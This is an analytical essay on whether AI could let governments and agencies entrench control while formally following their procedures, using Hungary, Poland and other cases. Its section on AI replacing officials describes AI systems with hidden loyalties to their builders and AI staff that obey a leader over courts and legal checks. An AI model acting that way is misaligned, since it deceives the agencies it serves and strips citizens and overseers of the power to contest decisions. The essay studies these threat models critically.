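# Whether AI-assisted institutions could entrench control while appearing to serve their stated values

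## What the claim is, and the terms it needs

Elections, courts, auditors and boards are meant to stop the people who run an institution from doing as they please with it. These checks can become ineffective even while the statutes remain in force and the hearings and annual reports continue. AI governance researchers are asking whether AI makes this easier to bring about and harder to reverse in governments, companies and regulators.

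In a hypothetical case, a national agency decides who receives disability benefits. An elected government appoints its head, an audit office inspects it every year, and its charter promises every claimant a fair hearing. An AI system sorts the claims and drafts the decisions, which officials sign. A second system from the same supplier drafts the agency's answers to the auditors and the appeals tribunal. Claimants who appeal get a courteous four-page reply, on time. The tribunal can overturn any decision, but it works from the file that the agency's system prepared, and in six years it has overturned none. A new minister promises to loosen the eligibility rules, then learns that nobody left in the department can change them without the supplier, whose contract does not oblige it to help. All of this is legal, but no one outside the agency can get a decision changed.

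A flawless agency would also go six years without a reversal, so we can't tell from the record alone whether this one is flawless. The problem is what would happen if it were wrong.

The claim is that AI makes it easier for the people who control an institution to entrench their control, and to keep it entrenched for longer, while the institution follows its procedures and continues to profess its stated values. Control is entrenched when the people subject to it can no longer contest or reverse it by ordinary means, such as voting, suing, appealing, striking or taking their business elsewhere. A government that wins four elections in a row is not entrenched if it could lose the fifth. Most constitutions deliberately make basic rights hard to repeal but still allow amendment, so this does not count as entrenchment here. An institution's stated values are the purposes it publicly says it serves,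 in a constitution, statute, charter or mission statement.

### Three versions of the claim

In the deliberate version, a leader uses AI to escape control under cover of proper procedure. Political scientists use the term "autocratic legalism" for dismantling checks on power through changes that are each legal in form. Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) adds a mechanism specific to AI. Rule-bound agencies can use a model's output only if somebody can check it against constitutions, statutes and procedure, so they have to turn broad legal texts into criteria specific enough to apply. These criteria help honest overseers, but whoever takes office next can also probe them until they learn what gets through. The reformers who build the system may be different people from the insiders who exploit it years later. Peterson uses a mathematical model, which can explain how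 the danger could arise but not how often it does.

The drift version of the claim doesn't require anyone to seek control. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes officials who go on signing decisions while they lose practical control of them, because software has already sorted, ranked and trimmed the record down to a few "reasonable" outcomes. Busy offices have little time for checking or dissent, which slow the work. This sometimes entrenches the control of the supplier, or of whichever unit sets the system's defaults. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that AI advisers could come to favour the companies that built them because nobody thought about how training might skew them. Where nobody gains, drift is still a serious failure of government, but it is harder to call it anyone's control.

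The well-meaning version of entrenchment is the hardest to object to from the inside. An institution believes, perhaps correctly, that its values are good, and so prevents others from overruling it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on two arguments that apply here. David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" is the mistake of inferring a right to command from knowing better. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity for arbitrary interference, so a kind ruler whom nobody can contest still dominates people. The paper is about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, but neither argument requires the ruler to be a machine. In a given year, a good ruler whom nobody can overrule may well get better results than a quarrelsome system of checks. But as 80,000 Hours notes, rulers whose position is secure have no incentive to keep serving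 other people once those people's interests become inconvenient.

A current example is the "constitution" that Anthropic has published to set out how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes a clause under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Critics in Lawfare object that Anthropic's framing overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model lies. The objection can hold even if Anthropic meant the clause sincerely, because Anthropic can rewrite it.

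### Power and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a wording they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three components:

- AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
- They use that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
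- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

An actor can acquire power by having better models than anyone else or by controlling the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor can also add AI to an advantage it already has, as when a government combines AI with a security apparatus. Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic. Epistemic disempowerment means that a few people shape what everyone else can know.

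Stead and Hobbs list five ways AI could entrench control. Heads of state and company leaders may stop needing the coalition of generals, officials or directors who could remove them. Ordinary people may lose the leverage they get from work, spending and military service. A lead in AI may reinforce itself until no rival can threaten the leader. Values built into AI systems may outlive the person who chose them. And a society may come to depend on these systems so heavily that it cannot do without them.

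Stead and Hobbs are concerned with the enduring disempowerment of most people in the world, a far larger catastrophe than a benefits office that answers to no one. The components still apply to a single institution if "a majority of people" is replaced with "the people subject to it". Keeping the components separate also prevents the common mistake of treating acquired power as entrenched power. A firm that AI makes enormously powerful has not entrenched its power if a competitor ruins it five years later.

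The sceptics' case also depends on scale. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may be less capable than its makers expect, a leading developer may lose its lead, and voters, journalists and civil society will fight for the influence they have. Doubts about how capable AI will become are a strong objection to predictions of world domination, but a much weaker one to worries about an agency that already holds its power by statute and needs only to stop answering for it. Resistance from voters and the press could work at either scale, provided, as 80,000 Hours says, that they can tell what is going on.

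### Accountability and formal compliance

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever questions the actor, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

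Each part excludes something that people often mistake for accountability. Publishing data is only transparency, because no particular body has to examine the data. Asking the public beforehand is consultation, since an actor gives account after acting. Bovens treats possible consequences as essential because they distinguish being answerable from volunteering information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still win people redress. The consequences can also be indirect, as when an audit office issues a report, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

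Formal compliance means following the letter of a procedure without being constrained by it. In the benefits agency, the actor, the forum and the explanation are all present, and the tribunal asks questions and hands down judgements. But no judgement it is in a position to reach will have any consequences for the agency. Counting penalties would not prove this, because Bovens's definition requires only the possibility of consequences. A tribunal that never punishes may work very well if officials behave because it might punish them.

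AI can also prevent people from questioning an institution. A litigant who wanted to challenge a US regulation because an agency misused AI in writing it would first have to know which regulations AI drafted. The administrative-law professor Bridget Dooling observes in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, September 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge such use in specific cases and that the text can pass undetected. Courts may therefore never hear the case, even though they keep their full power over the rule.

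All of this can happen without a corrupt overseer. An oversight body is any court, regulator, auditor, inspector, board or trust whose job is to check an institution. It is captured when it steadily comes to favour the interests of those it oversees over its mandate. The members of the invented tribunal may be fully independent, but they can see only what is in the file. New members might cure capture but would not help a tribunal that has no information of its own.

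### Legitimacy

An institution has legitimacy in the normative sense if it is entitled to rule, and in the sociological sense if people believe that it is. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call the sociological kind "descriptive" in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated decision systems to widen the gap between belief and entitlement because people rarely re-examine something they deal with every day, a computed result looks objective, and trade secrecy often keeps outsiders from inspecting the software. These reasons don't show how often the public misjudges such systems.

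An institution can use power well without having a right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does but has no right to manage it. Fairness and accuracy concern how someone should use power, while legitimacy concerns who may hold it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, finds the same limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board's reasoned rulings can make moderation less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta's holding that power.

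Abiri, who uses "legitimacy" in its sociological sense, also stresses the reverse failure, in which the public rejects an AI system that behaves well. A sceptic could argue from this that if people withdraw their acceptance when they get neither reasons nor a review of the decision, an institution that only imitates accountability should eventually be found out. However, the research Abiri draws on links acceptance partly to intelligible explanations, which an AI system can write with little effort whether or not anyone has reconsidered the decision.

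### What AI does in institutions in late 2026

The United States government has already moved some of its practical work to AI. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. The agency that runs Medicare processes four to five million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators, who use about 250 models to decide where to look. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an automated system helped cut the average time for a claim from 141 days to 81, although the department reports only 83% accuracy when it counts whole claims. Agencies are also turning to AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which a presenter told staff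 could do 80% to 90% of the work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents.

The overseers also use AI. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* reports that congressional staff draft hearing questions and amendments with chatbots, and that most of those who spoke to the Washington Post did not know the rules for doing so. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, citing Politico, says that House lawyers spend longer repairing AI-written bills than they would have spent writing them, and that staff know their own bills less well.

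Human sign-off, the requirement that a person approve what an automated system proposes, is under strain in places. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts and wanted instead to set tight limits on what AI agents may do. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended the human role at the same conference. Most of these systems draft, sort or flag, and officials still sign. This is enough to make the drift version a practical concern, but it is not evidence that anyone has used AI to escape a check.

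### What must hold for the claim to be true

The claim is a chain, and it needs every one of these links:

- The people who control an institution can shed its checks and leave its formal procedures standing.
- AI reduces their need for people who could refuse or resign, or else moves decisions away from the officials and voters who nominally make them.
- The institution can satisfy its rules on paper after the rules have stopped constraining it.
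- Oversight bodies fail to notice or fail to act, through capture or through lack of information, staff or power.
- The resulting control outlasts the elections, deaths, rivals and scandals that usually bring control to an end.
- AI accounts for a real part of the difference, compared with what the same people could have managed without it.

Multiplying the probabilities of each link, which would make the whole chain look unlikely, is sound only if the links are independent. Rost argues that checks work separately while rulers and ruled have roughly comparable abilities, but begin to fail together as the gap in ability becomes radical, because each depends on the same capacity for oversight. Overseers who can no longer follow what an institution is doing may therefore lose several checks at once.

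## How leaders have entrenched themselves through lawful steps

Elected leaders were dismantling the checks on their own power long before AI could help them. Any estimate of what AI adds has to start from how far they got without it and what stopped them.

### Why leaders turned to the law

"Executive coups", in which a freely elected president or prime minister suspends the constitution and takes full control at once, became rarer after the 1990s. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counts five in that decade but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Military coups against democracies also became rarer, partly because foreign donors began to cut aid to governments that had seized power illegally.

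Bermeo calls the slower method that has become more common "executive aggrandizement". Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, always through a vote or a lawful decree, so they can present every change as something the people asked for. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Few people will march over the membership of a disciplinary board, and a government can easily dismiss the judges who object as a special interest. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and also concluded that small steps divide and disorient the opposition.

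Some leaders amend or replace the constitution to make themselves hard to dislodge, while elections continue. Landau (2013) describes this practice in *Abusive Constitutionalism* and finds the standard defences against it hard to use or easy to avoid. One is "militant democracy", the German idea that a democracy may act against parties that would abolish it, but a party that constantly professes support for democracy is hard to ban. Another is the doctrine that courts may strike down an amendment that violates the constitution's own basic principles, which a leader can avoid by packing the court first.

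Leaders can do much of this without amending the constitution. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) examines how they use ordinary statutes like those in healthy democracies. Officials sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them. They prosecute opponents under existing criminal law, pass registration rules in the name of preventing fraud, and use surveillance powers meant for terrorists to collect material for blackmail. Foreign programmes for promoting democracy miss these practices because they mostly look for cruder abuses. According to Varol, the practices can appear anywhere, including the United States, and don't mark a particular type of regime.

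The term "autocratic legalism" comes from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who used it to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, adds that leaders who govern this way intend to stay in power indefinitely, that they learn from each other and follow a similar script, and that the earliest warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check them.

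Intent is hard to prove, though, and the leaders can make a reasonable case. Democracies often change their election and media laws, and as Bermeo points out, the institutions under attack are sometimes corrupt. President Rafael Correa of Ecuador rewrote the constitution, with 64% support in a referendum, after each of his three elected predecessors had been driven from office early. Poverty and inequality fell sharply under him. Motive matters less than whether, after all the changes, the opposition can still win and anyone can still overrule the winner.

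### Hungary from 2010

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament. The parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution in one vote. Orbán could therefore change any law, and in 2011 he passed a new constitution with only his own side's support.

Hungary's Constitutional Court was one of Viktor Orbán's first targets. His party, Fidesz, added judges, which looks like court-packing, but it also gave the court a new duty to hear complaints from individuals, which would bring in many more cases. Scheppele notes that Turkey had done the same a year earlier, and that in both countries critics couldn't tell whether the government was taking over the court or giving it the staff it needed.

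Fidesz still took three years to capture the Constitutional Court. In December 2012 the judges ruled against provisions that parliament had passed separately and then declared to be part of the constitution, a decision that Verfassungsblog (2026) calls creative resistance. But the court held that it could review only the procedure used to pass amendments, not their content, so a party with enough votes to follow the procedure faced little obstacle.

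Fidesz lowered the retirement age for all judges in the ordinary courts to 62. Because the most senior judges ran the courts, nearly half of the lower-court presidencies fell vacant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the change unlawful in 2012. A year later, Fidesz lifted the age limit for Constitutional Court judges. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), this allowed five judges Fidesz favoured to stay.

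Two-thirds majorities also filled the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the Media Council. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, points out that a two-thirds requirement is supposed to force parties to compromise. When one party has two-thirds by itself, it can choose everyone, and a later government with a smaller majority can't undo its choices. Control of the prosecution service was especially useful because a loyal chief prosecutor can protect members of the government by not bringing cases against them, which leaves no judgment for anyone to criticise. Péter Polt was chief prosecutor for most of the Orbán years before becoming president of the Constitutional Court.

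The Hungarian government did not need to censor newspapers, because businessmen close to Fidesz bought outlets that ran short of money after losing state advertising. In 2026 the country still had many media outlets, but public broadcasters and several large private ones heavily favoured the government. People who complained about this bias during campaigns faced short deadlines and strict rules on who could appeal. Civil society groups told Hispán's delegation that the Constitutional Court had annulled several supreme court judgments that found violations by public broadcasters.

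### Rules copied from respectable places

Orbán's government could defend many of these rules by naming a democracy that had something similar. Scheppele's best example is the electoral map. American politicians draw districts to favour their own party, and German law lets a district's size differ from the average by up to 15%. Few people call either country an autocracy because of this, since each has ways to limit the damage. American districts must have nearly equal populations, fifty separate states draw them, and courts can step in against the worst. District sizes hardly matter in Germany because seats from party lists bring the whole parliament into line with the national vote.

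Suppose a government copies the American habit and the German tolerance without either country's safeguard. If the average district has 100,000 voters, it can draw districts of 115,000 in opposition areas and 85,000 in areas that support it. The opposition then needs about 35% more voters for each seat. The harm comes only from combining the two rules, so someone who compares each rule with foreign practice will approve both.

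Other features of Hungary's system also helped the largest party. Voters choose 106 members in single-member districts, where the leading candidate wins, and 93 from national lists, with a compensation mechanism that has repeatedly increased the winner's share. A party can't register a national list unless it runs candidates in at least 71 districts, which is hard for a new or small party. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than in 2010. The seven elected members of the National Election Commission serve nine-year terms, and the current terms are due to end in September 2031.

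### The April 2026 election

Orbán lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (Uitz, 2026) reports that TISZA, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the vote. Turnout was close to 80%. In its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring office, found that voters had a genuine choice but that the playing field was not level. Observers rated the voting itself positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, according to *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, PACE's summary of Hispán's report.

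So the method has limits. An electoral system that rewards the largest party does so whichever party that is, and the opposition had united behind TISZA so thoroughly that only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990. Friendly media could not hide the state of the economy either. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* lists corruption, inflation, declining public services and the enrichment of insiders as the decisive issues. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived this kind of leader with similar ones where it didn't, and attributes survival to serious mistakes by the leaders, such as major policy blunders. That makes the result look less reassuring, since a more competent Orbán might still be in office.

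Orbán's control was not fully entrenched, since voters ended it by ordinary means after sixteen years, but his appointees were harder to remove. Two years into his rule, Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele warned in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that Fidesz was placing loyalists in long-term posts from which they could veto later governments' decisions. In 2026 these loyalists included Polt at the Constitutional Court and President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected to a five-year term in 2024. Both refused to resign when Magyar told them to.

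The constitution already allowed the president to be impeached, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the process. The government instead passed the Seventeenth Amendment, which ended President Sulyok's term and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, removing four of them, including Polt. The public had five days to comment. Zaikova reports in *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president* that Parliament approved the amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the vote. Sulyok called the procedure a breach of the rule of law, then signed the amendment. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

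Fidesz had also used a retirement age to force out senior judges in 2011, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals under Magyar perilous but necessary. András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court, thinks Magyar's course is justified if it leads to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. He holds this view even though Orbán's government cut short his own term after he criticised its reforms.

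The new government has a mixed record on making itself easier to overrule, which is a useful test of whether it is entrenching itself. The Seventeenth Amendment reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, so a later government could reverse more of Magyar's decisions. It also lets judges start the removal of the official who runs the court system. An earlier bill proposed limiting prime ministers, including Magyar, to eight years. But the Seventeenth Amendment also abolishes the Fiscal Council's veto, lets Magyar's majority elect the next president, and bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from running again, which mostly hurts the older parties.

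### Poland after 2023

Magyar could do all this because he had eight more seats than the 133 he needed to amend the constitution. Reformers in Poland could do less because they had too few seats.

Poland's Law and Justice party, partly following Orbán's model, started with appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal in 2015 and then moved on to the ordinary courts. Donald Tusk's coalition replaced it in 2023 with a majority in parliament, but not enough votes to amend the constitution or override vetoes by President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the lower house. Because Tusk had a plan to restore the courts, the European Commission released money it had withheld from Poland, but Duda's vetoes then blocked the plan. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, has also used the veto, and Uitz wrote in May 2026 that Tusk was still trying to work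 around it.

A government in this position can respect the legal powers of the people its predecessor installed, which leaves most of the damage in place, or bypass them on a doubtful reading of the law, which gives it weak grounds to object when the next government does the same. Tusk's government chose to bypass them in December 2023, when it used company law to replace the management of public television. Hungary avoided this choice only because TISZA won so heavily. With nine fewer seats, Magyar would have faced a hostile president, a hostile court and an election commission with five years left to serve, and he could not have lawfully removed any of them without their consent or that of other parties.

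### Leaders who survive by looking competent

Changes to the law make a leader harder to remove, but they don't explain why so many people keep voting for him. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2019) offers an explanation. It divides the public into a small, well-informed elite, who can tell whether the leader is competent, and everyone else, who judge by their living standards and what they hear. An incompetent leader can survive by keeping what the elite knows from reaching the majority. He buys off some of the elite, censors others, and uses propaganda to take credit for whatever goes well. Open violence works poorly for him because people take it as a sign that he is failing. People notice prices without any help from the press, so a long economic slump is also dangerous for him, which fits well with what happened in Hungary in 2026.

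Guriev and Treisman support the theory by grouping dictators by when they took power. Later groups killed fewer opponents and held fewer political prisoners than the group that took power in the 1980s, and their speeches focused more on economic performance and less on threats. According to Re: Russia, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg also finds that today's turn towards autocracy is slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

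However, violence may be coming back. Lindberg edits the annual report of V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries using the judgements of some 4,200 experts. The latest edition, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that freedom from torture got substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade. This is the first time it has been among the twenty indicators with the most widespread decline.

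The same report counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Another 18 were becoming more democratic. The 44 are home to 41% of the world's people, and governments in 32 of them had stepped up media censorship, the most common tactic. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, where 74% of the world's people live, and 87 democracies.

The size of the decline depends on the measure. Weighted by population, democracy is back to its 1978 level, largely because India and the United States have declined. The average country is back only to its 1995 level, about 10% below the 2012 peak. The scores are also expert judgements, and V-Dem says the true number of autocracies could be between 84 and 105. The United States is probably the most informative entry on lawful entrenchment. Nord and colleagues report that the score for Congress's power to constrain the president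 fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the scores for elections held steady.

### The people who had to go along

All of these leaders depended on other people, and winning them over or replacing them was slow. Orbán's majority could rewrite the constitution at will, but he still needed three years to get a constitutional court he could trust. Erdoğan's government removed thousands of judges. It also needed media owners, many of them holding companies that relied on state contracts, to control their own staff. These owners fired more than eighty journalists during the 2013 Gezi Park protests alone.

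People whom leaders expect to go along sometimes resist. When Law and Justice tried to take over Poland's courts in 2017, crowds protested and President Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed two of the three bills. Magyar came from Fidesz circles and broke with the party in 2024, during a scandal over a presidential pardon that an independent news site had revealed.

Judges' cooperation can also decide whether an election result takes effect. In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won a supermajority in the national legislature, and Bermeo, writing that month, cited it as a sign that voters could still take back power. The supreme court, loyal to the president, then annulled the legislature's acts one after another. V-Dem now ranks Venezuela among the least democratic countries. Landau and Dixon (2020) show in *Abusive Judicial Review* that judges in many countries have intentionally helped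 to undermine democracy by banning opposition parties, lifting term limits or suppressing legislatures that the opposition had won.

In Hungary, election officials counted the votes properly, and a president who owed his post to Fidesz signed the amendment that removed him from the presidency. Orbán left office peacefully, so nobody learned whether the police would have helped him stay.

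## How AI could replace the people whose cooperation leaders need

Orbán could never be sure that officials and police would help him if he tried to stay in office after losing an election. A leader whose officials were AI systems might have less reason to doubt that they would help.

### Officials who do not refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. AI that could do those people's jobs would remove the dependence, and a very small group could then seize a state. Much of the report, published by Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, concerns military robots. But it also describes a slower route, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power from inside the political system, as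 Orbán did, but uses AI to do work that used to need willing officials.

On this route, the leader would rely mainly on an AI workforce that obeys whoever is at the top. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, since there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. But a president has real authority over the executive branch, so a demand that its software carry out presidential directives sounds reasonable. Nobody has settled what the software should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and orders that it prioritize his directives and run only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in response, which helps him because he wanted their posts empty. The press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

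An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an agency while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. In 2025, Forethought judged that anyone who tried this with a prominent system would probably be noticed, but it expected detection to get harder if the builder had much better AI than the auditors or gave them too little access to the system. In that case, the head of the agency may be as badly deceived as the public.

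The last risk the report describes is that a leader could keep the best AI for a small circle, most easily by citing national security. The AI could then do the work of an enormous private staff of lawyers and campaign strategists. It could search a constitution for gaps nobody else had noticed, or find rules that look harmless individually but do harm in combination.

Ordinary administration may matter more than any of this. Governments often barely use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. A tax office with the power to audit anyone audits few people in practice, but with cheap AI labour it could audit every donor to the opposition. Forethought also singles out bodies such as electoral commissions, whose staff are there partly to say no to the executive.

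According to Forethought, its three risk factors all depend on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. Planning a string of landslide victories would surely require such AI. It is less clear that a tax office would need it, since the AI there only has to do an average auditor's work without questioning why particular people were selected for audit.

A reasonable argument for obedient staff is that voters elect ministers, not clerks, and that officials who can quietly obstruct a would-be autocrat can also obstruct a reformer. Also, if developers trained an AI system to refuse illegal orders, it might do so more reliably than a clerk who is afraid of losing their job. That would strengthen the check on leaders, as long as they could not have the system retrained.

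### How much protection a large staff gives

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government tells its tax office to audit the opposition's donors and nobody else. The job takes *n* people, and each of them independently has a 1% chance of refusing or of telling a journalist. The chance that all of them go along quietly is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one does not is

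1 − (0.99)^*n*

| People needed | Chance that at least one refuses or leaks |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

With 500 people, the secret is almost certain to come out, even if each person is 99% likely to keep it. With ten, it will probably stay secret. Replacing four-fifths of the 500 with AI still leaves a 63% chance that it comes out, so the leader gains more from replacing most of the remaining hundred.

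The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to refuse, but colleagues share a boss and a workplace, and they watch what the others do. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the whole office refuses and a 99% chance that nobody does. Each person's chance of refusing is still 1%, but so is the chance that anyone refuses, whether the office has ten people or 500. Real offices fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so the formula overstates how much protection a large staff gives.

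The formula also treats a leak and a refusal as equally damaging. One leaker can expose the whole scheme, but lone refusers do much less harm to it. In an office of 500, the formula predicts about five refusers, and the leader can sack five people. He can't easily sack an office that refuses together. He would also choose the ten people he trusted most as the last ten, which should lower the 1% figure.

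Five hundred copies of one AI model have had the same training, so they will usually either all comply with a given order or all refuse it. In the formula, they count as roughly one participant, and whoever trains the model sets that participant's chance of refusing.

### Loyalty against competence

Rulers have always had trouble with capable subordinates, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes what scholars of autocracy call the loyalty-competence tradeoff. Dictators usually pick loyal mediocrities, and as a result their states govern badly and can't handle a crisis. Elected leaders who want to stay in power for good face a similar choice. Where democracy has survived such leaders, it has done so largely because of their own blunders, so capable help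 with no risk of betrayal would be very useful to them.

In a Foreign Affairs article, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to let a ruler either monitor subordinates more closely, which discourages shirking and foot-dragging, or replace them.

China has tried monitoring government employees with an AI system called Zero Trust, which compared records on the work and personal lives of millions of them to find signs of corruption. Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), in the South China Morning Post, reported that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials although it ran in only 30 counties and cities. Gunitsky says that it drew on more than 150 government databases, and that local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

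Subordinates seem to have defeated a machine that threatened them, but the system also had an ordinary defect. One of its researchers, quoted by Futurism from Chen's report, said it was usually right but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. Humans made every final decision, and they can't do much with an unexplained accusation, whereas an informer may be lying but can at least say what he saw.

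Local officials were able to stop one pilot scheme, but not Beijing's policy of using AI to detect corruption. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken bribes to pay off the people judging the bids. A local anti-corruption official explained that there were too many tenders for anyone to look at every one. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the Communist Party's top discipline body is expanding such work.

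Catching embezzlers is good for the public. Corruption is different from disloyalty, but much the same tool can detect both. Gunitsky gives the example of AI spotting a change in an official's spending or meeting schedule, and people who are planning to defect also hold unusual meetings.

Replacing people with AI has gone less far. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Such presenters also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Gunitsky adds that Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

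The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that 50% of government sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the Dubai Media Office's wording. (Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that the government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt the tools. This gives agency heads little reason to keep people in the process who could slow it down.

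The Emirates' plan to convert half of its government services is still a target, and meeting it would not mean removing half of the government's officials. Many of the services may be routine, such as licence renewals. The country's rulers are also hereditary, so voters could not have removed them. The plan does show that a government that does not fear elections will publicly set a two-year deadline for handing decisions to software.

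### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the state without anyone intending it. Citizens influence a government by voting, and also indirectly, because it can't function without their work and taxes. On this view, states have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed people. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

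Competition pushes agencies and firms to replace people when machines are cheaper, because those that keep people on fall behind. Voters might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them would have more and more money to spend on changing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce each other until people's loss of influence was practically irreversible.

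Forethought compares replacing people with AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable to the people they no longer need to tax. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because no state relies on AI revenue yet and the curse doesn't affect every country. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so money that doesn't come from taxpayers seems to do the most damage where institutions are already weak.

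Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, made the same case in September 2026 in the first post on the team's blog. The post gives Ball's personal view, not the company's. It borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits on power that exist only on paper. Ball argues that political power has always rested on labour, because rulers needed soldiers and officials to cooperate and taxpayers to be willing to pay. If autonomous systems can supply force and data centres can supply revenue, Ball argues, rulers no longer need a bargain with society as a whole, and people could be losing their power even while "the routine of voting for our representatives is maintained".

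This comes from someone at OpenAI, which is notable because the power could end up with a company like OpenAI. Ball accepts that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy, but also does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions would be no better balanced.

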